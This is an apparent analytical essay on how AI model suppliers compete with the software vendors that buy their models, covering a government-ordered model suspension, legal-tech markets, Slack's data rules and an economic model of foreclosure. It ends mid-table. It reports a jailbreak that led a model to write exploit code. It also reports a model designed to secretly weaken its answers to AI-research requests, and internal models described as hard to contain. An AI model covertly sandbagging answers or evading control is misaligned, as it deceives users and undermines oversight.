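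The concern was a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had induced Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in that result. If the result is right, the order removed a model from the market over a capability that customers could get from cheaper models.

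#### What customers lost

Vendors that had adopted Fable had to return to an older Claude model or use a competitor's. The damage was limited because Opus 4.8 and the rest of the Claude range stayed available. Anthropic's head of product management had told Fortune that Fable scored 10 to 20 points higher than Opus 4.8 and other frontier models, so switching did reduce quality. But nobody could have built much around Fable in three days, and the same order six months later would have affected many more products.

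Security teams lost more. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, said in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) that the halt cut short companies' use of Mythos to find flaws and test their defenses. She added that a ban on foreign nationals can split a company's engineering team. More than a hundred executives, including some from Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the government to lift the ban. DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026) later put the number above 170. It also reported that Washington had refused Britain an exemption, and that French President Emmanuel Macron had said France would not buy models that someone could switch off overnight.

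On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. Fable came back first on Anthropic's own platforms, including its API and Claude Code, and later for customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Until then, a vendor that bought Claude through a cloud company was at a disadvantage against Claude Code.

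As concessions, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important new models and staff to help test them, and it trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also stopped harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging and sent them to Opus 4.8. A vendor's harness tuned for Fable could therefore end up running on a different model in the middle of a job. In September Anthropic released updated models with fewer such interruptions.

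#### What vendors could do about it

There is little public evidence that vendors changed their products or contracts because of the shutdown. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, told AI developers and their customers to evaluate whether they needed controls based on users' nationality. Such controls would be a heavy burden for a small company that sells worldwide, and they would not have helped in June, because Anthropic shut out Americans too.

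Use of Chinese open-weight models rose that month on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) linked the rise to customers trying to cut costs, not to fear of another shutdown.

Some of the usual precautions would have helped more than others. Windsurf had less than a week's notice and Cursor had 76 days, but Fable's customers had none, and no contract with Anthropic could have overridden a government order. A second cloud reseller would not have helped, because the order applied to the model wherever it ran. A second model supplier would have helped only partly, because the White House asked OpenAI in the same month to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI released it in stages. The most useful precaution was probably to keep an older model's instructions and tests in working order, so that the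 product could switch back to that model within hours.

Claude Code lost Fable just as competing vendors did, so the directive did not give Anthropic's product an advantage over theirs. Anthropic opposed the directive and lost sales while it was in force, so it was not using safety as a pretext, whatever the government's motives.

### Models that suppliers use but do not sell

Anthropic disclosed in August that it had a model, called Model 2, that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos 5. Its staff used both models "heavily" for programming, agent work and generating data, but the company had no plans to release Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company told Axios that it routinely trains experimental versions it does not intend to sell. Model 2's improvement over Mythos 5 was smaller than the improvement from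 Opus 4.6 to Mythos.

By November the gap between internal and public models had apparently grown. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cited more than two dozen sources who said many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest models could be released safely. The models had proved difficult to contain or control in internal tests. Some staff thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted to stop training new models. There was also debate about keeping future frontier models for internal use only.

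The sources were anonymous, and "many" could mean a small share of the staff. But the companies certainly have stronger models than they sell. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years.

The most immediate consequence for a vendor is that a competitor's engineers may have better tools. Suppose the Claude Code team and a vendor's team would each complete ten improvements a month with the best public model, but an internal model makes the Claude Code team 20 percent faster. After a year, Claude Code would have 24 more improvements than the vendor's product. The vendor can copy the ones users can see, but only after Claude Code has released them. The true speedup could be much larger, or it could be close to zero because engineers also spend time on decisions that a model cannot make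 for them.

Vendors also get some benefit. Data from an internal model can improve the next public one, which vendors can buy. Delayed releases also give open-weight models time to catch up with the models on sale. In early December the best open-weight model was 93 days behind the public frontier. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released nothing stronger for three months and Moonshot kept its pace, that gap would nearly close, but open-weight models would still be behind the suppliers' internal models.

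A larger change would follow if suppliers sold the results of their best models instead of access to them. Mills reports that some people see this as a solution, with frontier models staying inside the companies and outsiders using them through products for business, science and mathematics. Claude Security already works this way. A programming tool like this would accept a task, run the internal model on the supplier's servers and return only the finished code. The supplier's harness would run the whole job, so the vendor's harness would not be needed. Companies that sell code editors could then resell the supplier's finished work or compete with it using weaker models.

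The safety argument for such a product would be weaker in programming than in security scanning, because a scanner returns a list of flaws and patches, while a programming tool can return almost any software, including harmful software. Anthropic's large computing commitments also give it a strong financial reason to keep selling new models through its API.

### Safety reasons and commercial advantage

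There was a good case for restricting Mythos. Glasswing's first 50 or so members found more than 10,000 serious flaws in under two months, or about 200 each. A team that could verify and repair 20 a week would need ten weeks for its share, about as long as Anthropic waited before it released Fable. If Anthropic had sold Mythos to everyone in April without strong safeguards, attackers could have searched for the same flaws while members were still repairing them. Anthropic also expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, so defenders had limited time.

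The restriction protected some defenders much better than others. The Linux Foundation, one of Anthropic's partners, warned in *Introducing Project Glasswing* against concentrating the best security tools among organizations "with the cash and the headcount." The restriction also did not hold perfectly. Within weeks, Anthropic was investigating reports that a small group of unauthorized users had gained access to Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown*.

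Anthropic also had commercial reasons to limit access. It was short of computing power that spring, and a general release would have brought demand it might not have been able to meet. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing." That charge is less convincing because OpenAI later held back its own product, Astra, and had no reason to support a rival's sales pitch.

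The partner list is further evidence that Anthropic was not trying to weaken competitors. The partners that received Mythos for free included Google and Microsoft, which make their own models, and CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security software.

Fable's limits on AI research are more suspicious. Anthropic had designed the model to deliberately weaken its answers to some requests about building frontier AI systems, without telling the user. It estimated that this would affect 0.03 percent of traffic. But the affected requests would come disproportionately from people developing competing models, possibly including vendors such as Cursor. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes the researcher Jeremy Howard, who objected that Anthropic could use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried. Dean Ball,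 a former White House adviser who later joined OpenAI, said the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies used safety to justify monopolistic behavior.

Anthropic apologized within a day and said it would make the limits visible, but it did not say it would remove them. Safety could be a reason for these limits too, because faster AI research could produce dangerous models sooner. But Anthropic's own research could do the same, and the limits on Fable did not slow it.

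The scope and timing of a restriction are therefore evidence about its purpose. A limit on writing exploits addresses a specific danger, while a limit on training competing models serves a commercial interest at least as well. Safety is the more likely reason if a supplier relaxes a restriction once customers have repaired the flaws or rivals sell equally capable models. Anthropic widened access to Mythos in stages and cut its price. But it used Mythos 5 in its own scanner before offering the model to most other security vendors, and it has not explained why a vendor with an equally restricted design had to wait.

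Records of applications would help show whether a supplier discriminates against its competitors. Suppose 100 companies that do not compete with the supplier and 40 that do apply for a restricted model, and 80 of the noncompetitors and 20 of the competitors meet its security requirements. If the supplier approves 90 percent of the qualified companies in each group, it accepts 72 noncompetitors and 18 competitors. The security requirements then explain the whole difference between the overall approval rates of 72 and 45 percent, which could otherwise look like discrimination. If the supplier approved only 10 of the 20 qualified competitors, they would have good reason to complain. An outside auditor would also have to check that the requirements were necessary, since a supplier could write them to exclude its rivals.

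The best evidence of whether a supplier is keeping a model internal for safety reasons is how it limits its own use of the model. Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and said the company had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. Such a delay slows Anthropic's own work and gives it no advantage over vendors. If a supplier instead called a model too dangerous to sell but let its product teams use it freely to build competing software, vendors would have reason to doubt the explanation.

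## Model suppliers enter legal and other business software

Like programmers, lawyers work mostly with text, and by 2026 many used AI tools from vendors that bought their models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. On January 30, 2026, Anthropic offered lawyers its own tool, as it had for programmers with Claude Code. Investors sold shares in legal publishers within days, but the publishers' revenue kept growing.

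### What Anthropic's legal plug-in did

The tool was an addition to Claude Cowork, which adapts Claude Code for people who don't program. A user gives Claude access to a folder and assigns it a task, such as drafting a report from the files there. Anthropic's *Customize Cowork with plugins* lists plug-ins for sales, finance, marketing, law and other office work.

According to the law firm Allens' *AI and the legal profession* (2026), the legal plug-in mainly reviewed contracts against a company's playbook, a document that sets out which terms the company prefers and which it will accept. Claude flagged clauses that departed from the playbook and drafted changes to them. It could also sort incoming nondisclosure agreements by how much attention they needed, check compliance with privacy laws and prepare standard replies.

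Little of this was technically new. Vibe Index's *legal* describes the plug-in as text files with instructions for Claude, plus connections to programs such as Slack, Box and Microsoft 365. Damien Behan of the law firm Brodies pointed out that anyone could download the instructions and use them with another company's model, and that law firms already had similar ones (Goodman, *How legal tech and Anthropic are responding to the SaaSpocalypse*). DIGIT reported that Anthropic warned that licensed attorneys should review the results.

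But the plug-in showed how easily a model supplier could sell directly to a vendor's customers. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Sends Legal Tech Market Warning With New AI Tool* (2026) described products that add little to a purchased model as the most at risk.

### The fall in share prices

The largest falls came on Tuesday, February 3. Thomson Reuters owns the legal database Westlaw, and RELX owns its main competitor, LexisNexis. The table combines that day's falls from Morningstar's *Thomson Reuters, RELX, and Wolters Stocks Crushed* with later growth figures from the companies:

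| Company | Share price, February 3 | Revenue growth over a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters | −16% | 9% in its legal business, third quarter of 2026 |
| RELX | −14% | 10% in its legal business, first nine months of 2026 |
| Wolters Kluwer | −13% | 6% across the company, first nine months of 2026 |

Shares of LegalZoom, which sells legal documents and services to consumers and small businesses, fell 19.7 percent, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software* (2026). The selling spread to other software and data companies, including Salesforce, Adobe and Experian. Goodman says legal technology shares lost more than $285 billion over five trading days, but the three publishers in the table were worth much less than that in total, so the figure must include a much wider group of companies.

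The plug-in was not the only cause. Investors had worried about AI since the previous summer, and the plug-in gave them a specific product to worry about. Thomson Reuters' shares had already lost about 22 percent in 2025. By the end of February 3, RELX's shares were worth little more than half their peak a year earlier.

Some of the fear eased on February 24, when Anthropic presented itself as a partner. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Makes Next AI Push with Harvey, LegalZoom and Intapp* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced connections between Claude and the three companies' products. LexisNexis added Anthropic's legal plug-in to its own AI service the same day. Thomson Reuters' shares rose 11 percent and RELX's rose 5.5 percent. These gains were only a partial rebound, since a share that has fallen 16 percent must rise 19 percent to recover.

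Reuters (2026) reported that Thomson Reuters' Canadian shares were down about 15 percent for the year by November 11, compared with 33 percent on February 3. If both figures refer to the same listing, the shares had risen about 27 percent since February. Investors were now worried instead that spending on AI would reduce profits. RELX was worth £51 billion in October, after a year that *Relx defies AI disruption fears as growth holds firm* (Koopman, 2026) calls volatile.

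### Whether customers left

A share price reflects the profits investors expect many years ahead, so it can fall sharply before a company loses any customers. In a simple model, a company is worth P/(r − g), where P is next year's profit, r is the annual return investors require and g is the rate at which they expect profit to grow. If r is 8 percent and g is 5 percent, the company is worth 33.3 times next year's profit. If investors lower g to 4.5 percent, its value falls 14 percent, to 28.6 times that profit. A cut of half a percentage point in expected growth could explain all of RELX's fall.

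Michael Kennedy of the law firm Addleshaw Goddard told Goodman that investors were betting against the publishers' growth more than their survival. Artificial Lawyer considered even that too pessimistic for companies with so much legal data (*Claude Crash Impact on Thomson Reuters + LexisNexis is Irrational*, 2026). The better argument for selling the shares was that Thomson Reuters' growth depended on software that automates legal tasks, which Anthropic could imitate more easily than a database (Morningstar's *Thomson Reuters Shares Slide After Anthropic Unveils AI Tool Targeting Legal-Workflow Business*).

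Sales figures show no sign that customers are leaving in large numbers. Thomson Reuters (2026) reported that revenue from legal professionals rose from $721 million in the third quarter of 2025 to $788 million a year later. RELX's legal business grew slightly faster than the 9 percent that RTTNews' *RELX reaffirms FY outlook* (2025) reported for the first nine months of 2025. Wolters Kluwer (2026) also reported continued growth. Koopman attributes RELX's legal growth to law firms' greater use of AI research tools, the same technology that had frightened investors.

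However, the growth figures rule out only a sudden collapse, because a gradual loss of customers would be slow to appear in sales. Thomson Reuters gets 88 percent of its revenue from recurring sources, mostly subscriptions. If all its customers had three-year contracts that expired evenly over time, only 22 percent of the contracts would expire in the eight months from February through September. If 10 percent of those customers then left, the company would lose 2.2 percent of its customers overall. Higher prices and new products could easily make up for the lost revenue.

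In May, an adviser quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Pushes Deeper Into Legal Work With Claude Updates* said many clients were deciding whether to invest next in general AI subscriptions or specialized legal tools. Large law firms have less to gain from switching to general subscriptions than Cursor's individual users did, because Anthropic does not offer its subscription discount to big customers.

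### What legal vendors have that suppliers lack

Court opinions are public, but a collection that lawyers can search and rely on is expensive to build. Thomson Reuters (2026) says its AI assistant, CoCounsel Legal, draws on 1.9 billion documents from Westlaw and Practical Law, a library of guidance written by lawyers.

Citation checking is harder to replace. A model can quote a 2015 decision perfectly and still give bad advice if a higher court reversed it in 2019, because the reversal does not change the text of the original decision. Westlaw's citation-checking service, KeyCite, has 1.4 billion signals about whether authorities are still valid.

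Thomson Reuters tested how often the source cited for a claim supported it, which gives some idea of how much good sources help. Kardos-Nyheim (2026) reports in *How we built Thomson* that the company's own model scored 0.83 using Westlaw and Practical Law, while two leading frontier models scored 0.65 and 0.68 using the open web.

Much of that gap probably comes from the sources rather than the model. LawNext's *Thomson Reuters launches Thomson, its own proprietary LLM* (2026) reports that the Thomson Reuters model did not lead when every model was limited to the web, but did when they all had the company's content. This suggests that training a model to use a particular database also helps.

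The vendors' other advantages are weaker or belong to other companies. Law firms keep their files in document systems such as iManage and NetDocuments, which control who may see each client's papers. Anthropic doesn't own these systems, but neither does Thomson Reuters or Harvey, a startup that sells an AI assistant to law firms. Vendors could once offer audit trails, which record what an AI tool did and which sources it used, as a feature that general chatbots lacked. Anthropic now includes an audit trail when it hosts agents for customers.

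Liability terms may affect a law firm's decision to buy software, but they offer limited protection. A vendor can agree to terms on confidentiality, security and compensation for certain losses, but it will rarely accept responsibility for the advice its software gives. A lawyer who files a brief with a false citation still has to answer to the court. Thomson Reuters calls its products "fiduciary-grade," which is its own standard for accuracy and accountability and does not commit it to pay for mistakes.

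Anthropic has filled many of Claude's gaps by connecting it to other companies' products. In May it released 12 more legal plug-ins and over 20 connectors, including ones for iManage, NetDocuments, Thomson Reuters and Harvey (Anthropic's *Claude per il settore legale* (2026)). Some of the other connectors offer substitutes for the big legal publishers. One gives Claude free access to CourtListener, a nonprofit collection of millions of US court opinions, and another, Descrybe, can check whether later courts have questioned a decision. Seth Chandler, quoted in beSpacific's *Anthropic just rolled out Claude for Legal* (2026), argued that the CourtListener connector bypasses the "Westlaw/Lexis duopoly." That may be true for routine research, but a firm with a large case has good reason to keep paying for Westlaw or Lexis, which are more complete.

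### How Thomson Reuters buys and builds models

In 2023 Thomson Reuters bought Casetext, a startup that had built the assistant CoCounsel on OpenAI's GPT-4. By early 2026 CoCounsel used several models, including custom ones from OpenAI, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Anthropic legal tool jolts share price of global legal data leaders*.

Thomson Reuters then rebuilt CoCounsel Legal on Anthropic's Agent SDK, which is based on Claude Code's harness. It showed the new version at an Anthropic event on February 24, three weeks after Anthropic's plug-in had helped cut its market value by a sixth. Thomson Reuters now depended on Anthropic for both the model and the basis of its harness, whereas Cursor bought Claude but wrote its own harness.

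In August Thomson Reuters reduced that dependence by launching its own model, Thomson. Kardos-Nyheim writes that customers had been asking what it meant to depend on another company's architecture and pricing. Much as Cursor had, the company started with an open-weight model and trained it further on its own material. LawNext reports that the project cost about $40 million over two years, including staff, and that the final training run cost only $450,000.

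Published accounts of the base model differ. LawNext names Qwen 3.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, while Kardos-Nyheim names Snowdon, from a laboratory that Thomson Reuters founded with Imperial College London. Both could be right if the laboratory built Snowdon on Qwen. Thomson Reuters has changed the base model about half a dozen times, so it does not depend on any one developer's next release.

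Cursor trains on its customers' data, but Thomson Reuters has its own experts recreate the tasks instead. This costs more but avoids difficult discussions with law firms about their clients' confidential information.

Thomson was first used in Tabular Analysis, a CoCounsel feature that can answer 100 questions about each of 10,000 documents. If each document has 5,000 tokens, each answer has 50, and the model reads each document once to answer all the questions, the job takes 50 million input tokens and 50 million output tokens. At the Sonnet prices used earlier, $3 and $15 per million, it would cost $900. Because the work is repetitive and uses many tokens, a cheaper specialized model can save a good deal of money.

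For other work, CoCounsel still uses whichever model suits the task, and administrators can replace Thomson with another model in Tabular Analysis. Thomson Reuters therefore has a credible alternative to some of what it buys, but not yet to the harness. The company has also discussed licensing Thomson to law firms and corporations, which would make it a model supplier as well as a software vendor.

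### Harvey's two kinds of supplier

The OpenAI Startup Fund was an early investor in Harvey, a legal AI company, and in 2024 Harvey worked with OpenAI on a custom model for case law. In May 2025 Harvey added models from Anthropic and Google. By then, several general models outperformed Harvey's original system on Harvey's own test. A custom model can lose its advantage quickly, which is why Thomson Reuters keeps replacing the model on which its own is built.

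Harvey also lacked a legal database as good as Westlaw. In June 2025 it agreed with LexisNexis to add US case law and Shepard's, LexisNexis's citation checker, to its product. Harvey buys models from companies that also offer tools to lawyers, and legal content from a publisher with a competing AI assistant. It can switch models, but the only close substitute for LexisNexis is Westlaw, whose owner also competes with Harvey.

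Harvey owns its software for organizing legal work and has relationships with large firms. Investors considered these valuable even after the plug-in appeared. Goodman reported in early 2026 that Harvey was in talks to raise $200 million at a valuation of $11 billion, and it completed the deal in March. That month, investors were paying more for a company built on other people's models and case law, while shares in the owners of the case law remained depressed. This is partly because Harvey was growing much faster, from a smaller base.

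Harvey now also has a connector that lets Claude users consult it without leaving Claude. The connector may bring Harvey more use, but it makes Claude the place where lawyers start work, and they can try Anthropic's own plug-in there first. Max Junestrand, chief executive of Legora, a Harvey rival that builds on Claude, argued that a plug-in is very different from a platform that hundreds of legal teams use together. That is true of the January version of Anthropic's plug-in, but Anthropic added many of the missing connections within four months.

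Fortune (2026) describes Anthropic as both a partner and a competitor of these companies, as it was for Cursor. Unlike in the coding cases, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has so far publicly cut off a legal vendor or refused it a new model because of who owned it.

### Granola after OpenAI's recording feature

Granola, a London startup, makes an app that transcribes meetings and uses the transcript to fill out the notes a user typed during the meeting. It buys language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. In June 2025 OpenAI added a recording feature to ChatGPT's Mac app that also transcribed and summarized meetings, at first only for customers on its Team plan.

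Granola had raised money the month before at a valuation of $250 million. In March 2026 it raised another $125 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion. OpenAI's feature did not stop the company from growing or attracting money, but the valuation is an investors' forecast and does not show how many users Granola might have gained without OpenAI's competition.

Token costs help explain why Granola had an easier time than Cursor. An hour of conversation is about 9,000 words, or roughly 12,000 tokens. At Sonnet's list price, reading the transcript and writing 1,000 tokens of notes costs about 5 cents, so a user with 100 hour-long meetings a month costs Granola about $5, plus the cost of transcription. A programmer's agent can use $5 worth of tokens in one long job. When tokens are such a small expense, a model supplier gains little advantage over an app vendor by getting them more cheaply, and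 customers can choose the app they like better.

Granola also holds records of what people said in meetings, which are useful to its suppliers' agents. In early 2026 it changed how it stored notes on users' computers, and some users complained that their own AI agents could no longer read the notes. Granola then expanded its official interfaces for outside software.

### When the supplier needs the vendor's data

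An agent can't reply usefully to a customer unless it can see what the customer asked for. That information may be in a contract system, a sales database or a conversation among colleagues, and the company that makes the software controls whether and how outside agents can access it. This control lets vendors limit what model suppliers can offer, much as suppliers can limit vendors.

Salesforce sells its own AI agents as well as sales software, and it owns the messaging service Slack. On May 29, 2025, Slack changed its API terms to prohibit outside companies from copying messages in bulk, keeping long-term copies or using them to train language models. This hurt Glean, which builds a searchable index of everything an employer's staff are allowed to read, including Slack messages and documents. Glean told its customers that the change would hamper their use of their own data.

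Slack offered a search interface instead. An outside app sends a query, Slack returns the matching messages, and the app uses them for that task without keeping them. This works for finding out what a team decided about a deadline. It works less well for spotting a pattern across years of messages, or for ranking a Slack conversation against an email and a contract, because the app sees only the messages that Slack's search returns.

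Slack also limited new commercial apps outside its official marketplace to reading 15 messages a minute from a channel's history. At that rate, reading 10 million messages would take about 463 days. An app that a customer built for its own use could make 50 requests a minute for up to 1,000 messages each, so it could read the same messages in 200 minutes.

Salesforce said it made the change to protect customers' data, and that reason is sound. Each outside copy of a company's private messages gives hackers another target, and a copy may remain after an employee deletes the original or loses permission to see it. But the rules also protected Salesforce's business, because customers that trusted Glean could not choose to accept that risk, and Salesforce's own AI products did not face the same restrictions.

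Slack's terms did not shut out the model suppliers. Anthropic's legal plug-in included a Slack connector that let Claude consult messages under those terms. The terms were hardest on companies like Glean, whose product depended on keeping a copy of the messages.

Thomson Reuters has a similar arrangement for its legal content. Its connector gives Claude access to CoCounsel, which does the research and returns a cited answer, so Anthropic does not get a copy of Westlaw. If CoCounsel uses Claude for that research, Anthropic earns money from the tokens used on both sides of the connector, but Thomson Reuters keeps the database and continues to provide the research.

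Slack is in a stronger position than Westlaw to set such terms, because a company's old Slack messages usually exist only in Slack. If Thomson Reuters made its connector too expensive or too limited, Claude could still read the underlying court opinions on CourtListener.

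## When a supplier gains by disadvantaging its customers

Slack's rules favored Salesforce's own AI products over Glean's. But a company that makes its customers' products worse can lose the money those customers pay it. A model supplier that competes with the software vendors it supplies faces the same trade-off. Economists call it foreclosure when a firm that controls an input weakens rivals who need that input, and they have long disagreed about when foreclosure is profitable.

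### The case for supplying a rival

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, warned that the makers of the most capable models could extend their market power into applications. Training such a model costs a great deal and running it costs little, which favors a few large producers. They expected intense competition among less capable models.

The traditional objection is that a monopolist does not need to shut out its rivals, because it can profit from them through the price it charges for the input. Suppose customers pay $100 a month for a programming tool. The model costs the supplier $20 to run, and the rest of the tool costs $10 whoever makes it. If the supplier sells the finished tool itself, it gains $70. If competing vendors sell it instead, a monopoly supplier can charge them $90 for the model and still gain $70. If one vendor makes a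 tool worth $110 to customers, the supplier can charge that vendor $100 and gain $80, so it is better off with the vendor in business. Barnett (2026) reviews this critique and uses the phrase "precrime antitrust" when discussing claims that AI companies will extend their power in this way.

The objection assumes that the supplier can charge vendors as much as it likes. If competition from other suppliers holds the price of the model to $50, the supplier gains only $30 from a vendor's customer but $70 from its own. It therefore gains another $40 when a vendor's customer moves to its own tool, and loses $30 when one moves to a tool that runs on a competitor's model.

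### Besanson's formula

Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, expresses a similar trade-off as a formula. (Inference means running a trained model.) In the paper's setup, one supplier sells access to several vendors and also sells its own application. The supplier first sets an access fee and the quality of service each vendor will get. The vendors decide whether to accept those terms, then improve their products and set their prices. Customers then choose among the applications.

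Service here means speed, reliability, the length of text the model accepts, and access to features. A supplier can worsen any of these without raising its price, and outsiders would find it hard to notice.

The quality of an application is αq + (1 − α)e, where q is the level of service the vendor gets from the model, e is the vendor's own effort, and α is the weight on service. If α = 0.6 and the supplier cuts a vendor's service from 0.6 to 0.4, the quality of the vendor's application falls by 0.12. The vendor could make up for this by raising its effort by 0.3, but it will probably reduce its effort instead, because each improvement earns less when fewer customers use the application.

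The supplier makes the most profit when the gap between the service it gives itself and the service it gives a rival is:

Δq* = (1/γ){α·m_U·s_U[(1 − s_U) + s] − pρη/q_i*}

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Δq* | The gap in service, q_U* − q_i* | Calculated |
| q_U* | Service the supplier gives its own application, from 0 to 1 | Calculated |
| q_i* | Service it gives each rival, from 0 to 1 | Calculated |
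| α | Weight of the service in an application's quality | 0.6 |
| m_U | Supplier's margin on a customer of its own application | 1 |
| s_U | Its application's share of all customers | 0.3 |
| s | Each rival's share | 0.1 |
| γ | How steeply the cost of better service rises | 0.2 |
| p | Fee that each active rival pays | pρ = 0.08 |
| ρ | Probability that a rival is active | Included in pρ |
| η | Percentage change in ρ when service changes by 1 percent | 0.5, 1 or 1.25 |

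The first part of the formula measures what the supplier gains by winning customers. The (1 − s_U) term represents customers it does not yet have, some of whom it wins by giving its own application better service. The s term represents a rival's customers, some of whom switch to the supplier when it gives that rival worse service. The second part, pρη/q_i*, is the access revenue the supplier loses when poor service drives rivals away. The supplier discriminates only if the first part is larger than the second.

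In the example, the supplier's own service is α·m_U·s_U(1 − s_U)/γ = 0.6 × 1 × 0.3 × 0.7 / 0.2 = 0.63. It improves a rival's service until the extra cost equals the extra fees minus the profit on customers it loses to that rival, so 0.2q_i = 0.08η/q_i − 0.018. Solving this for three values of η gives:

| η | Supplier's own service | Rival's service | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
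| 1 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.04 |
| 1.25 | 0.63 | 0.66 | None in the supplier's favor |

These values are illustrative. The example holds market shares and pρ fixed, although both would change somewhat with the quality of service. The gap closes when η reaches about 1.13, and above that the supplier has no reason to discriminate.

η covers every way a vendor can respond to worse service. It can close, move to another supplier, or send part of its traffic elsewhere. Anything that makes switching easier therefore reduces the supplier's incentive to discriminate, even if no vendor actually leaves.

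At η = 0.5, about four-fifths of the gap arises because good service earns the supplier more in its own application than in someone else's. If the supplier gained nothing when a rival lost customers, the 0.018 would disappear from the equation, and the gap would still be 0.18. Even a reliable measurement of worse service would therefore not prove that a supplier meant to weaken its competitors.

### What changes when vendors pay by the token

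Besanson assumes that vendors pay a flat fee, in which case the supplier loses access revenue only when a vendor leaves. In practice, vendors pay by the token, so the supplier also loses revenue whenever a vendor loses a customer.

The earlier comparison of two $200 plans assumed that serving tokens costs the supplier 15 percent of their list price. On that assumption, the supplier earns $153 from a median user who consumes $180 of tokens through a vendor, and $173 from the same user on its own plan. If poor service drives median users away from the vendor, the supplier gains only if more than 88 percent of them switch to its own plan.

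A light user who consumes $60 of tokens earns the supplier $51 through the vendor and $191 as a subscriber to the supplier's own plan, so the supplier needs to win only 27 percent of the light users who leave the vendor to come out ahead. A heavy user who consumes $5,000 of tokens earns the supplier $4,250 through the vendor, if the vendor can afford to keep serving that user, but costs the supplier $550 on its own plan. The supplier would therefore gain most by attracting the vendor's lightest users.

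If the vendor pays half the list price, its median user earns the supplier only $63, and the supplier can gain by disadvantaging the vendor if it wins 36 percent of the users who leave. A large vendor that negotiates lower token prices therefore also becomes less valuable to the supplier as a customer.

### How readily vendors switch

Nobody has measured η for model suppliers, but studies of how customers use models give some indication of it. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that apps on OpenRouter commonly used several models at once. These apps are not typical, because they chose a service whose main purpose is to offer many models.

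*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) added data from Microsoft's Azure. The share of firms that used several models had grown, but most firms still concentrated their use on one, which suggested that they were experimenting with the others rather than relying on them. The firms were not necessarily trapped, because a vendor that has tested a second model and keeps it in reserve can threaten to switch even if it rarely uses that model.

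In Besanson's formula, a lower token price makes discrimination more attractive, because the supplier has less revenue to lose. If pρ falls by half in the example while η stays at 1, the gap rises from 0.04 to 0.23, and it returns to 0.04 only if η doubles. AI as Normal Technology's *Up the Stack* argues that competition will push the price of running models toward its cost, and that the laboratories' most likely route to lasting profit is through applications, work inside large companies, and deliberately building switching costs.

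Competition among suppliers makes it easier for vendors to leave, but it also makes each vendor worth less to its supplier. It could therefore help or hurt vendors, depending largely on whether suppliers succeed in building those switching costs.

Besanson considers switching costs in a two-period extension. The supplier treats vendors well at first so that they build on its model, then lowers the quality of its service until they are almost ready to leave. Suppose a vendor could earn $10 million a year with another supplier, but moving would cost it $3 million. If the vendor looks only one year ahead, the current supplier can let service deteriorate until the vendor earns $7 million.

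A supplier that deliberately disadvantaged its customers would be hard to distinguish from one that was short of computing power. Shortly before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, developers complained that Opus 4.6 had become worse, and some suspected that the company was diverting computing power to Mythos. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately. Besanson treats the episode only as something to test, since capacity limits or changes in how people used the model could have led to the same complaints.

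### When the supplier withholds a stronger model

Another extension covers suppliers that keep their best model from most customers. The tier gap, τ, is the difference in capability between the restricted model and the best one on general sale, divided by the restricted model's capability. If the restricted model scores 80 on a test and the public one scores 60, τ is 0.25. A second measure, κ, is the share of paying customers who cannot get the restricted model.

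The supplier's gain from restricting access rises with τ if some customers lack the restricted model, and with κ if that model is better than the alternative. In Besanson's theory, the restricted model multiplies the quality of service by 1 + τ. If quality is 0.5 without access and τ is 0.3, a company with access gets 0.65. If α is 0.6, its application is 0.09 better than that of an otherwise identical rival without access. Under the theory's formula for customer choice, the company then gets about 9 percent more customers than that rival.

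For Mythos Preview, Besanson puts τ between 0.25 and 0.40 in cybersecurity and κ at 0.95. κ cannot be a simple count of the share of customers excluded, because Anthropic had more than 300,000 business customers and gave the model to a few dozen organizations, which would put that share above 0.99.

This extension probably exaggerates the gain. It leaves out the revenue a supplier gives up by refusing to sell its best model, which would have been considerable for Mythos at five times the price of Opus. It also assumes that the advantage lasts as long as the supplier withholds the model, but another supplier can end it sooner by releasing an equally good one.

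A restriction that profits the supplier can still benefit the public. If releasing a model to everyone would cause $10 billion of damage and restricting it would prevent 80 percent of that, the restriction is worthwhile as long as customers lose less than $8 billion from reduced competition and delayed use. Besanson judged that Project Glasswing was probably legitimate caution, because Anthropic had explained the restriction, included competitors among its partners and promised a path to wider release.

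### Besanson's ranking of suppliers

Besanson applied the theory to four companies, using public data from April 2026:

| Company | Implied gap | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
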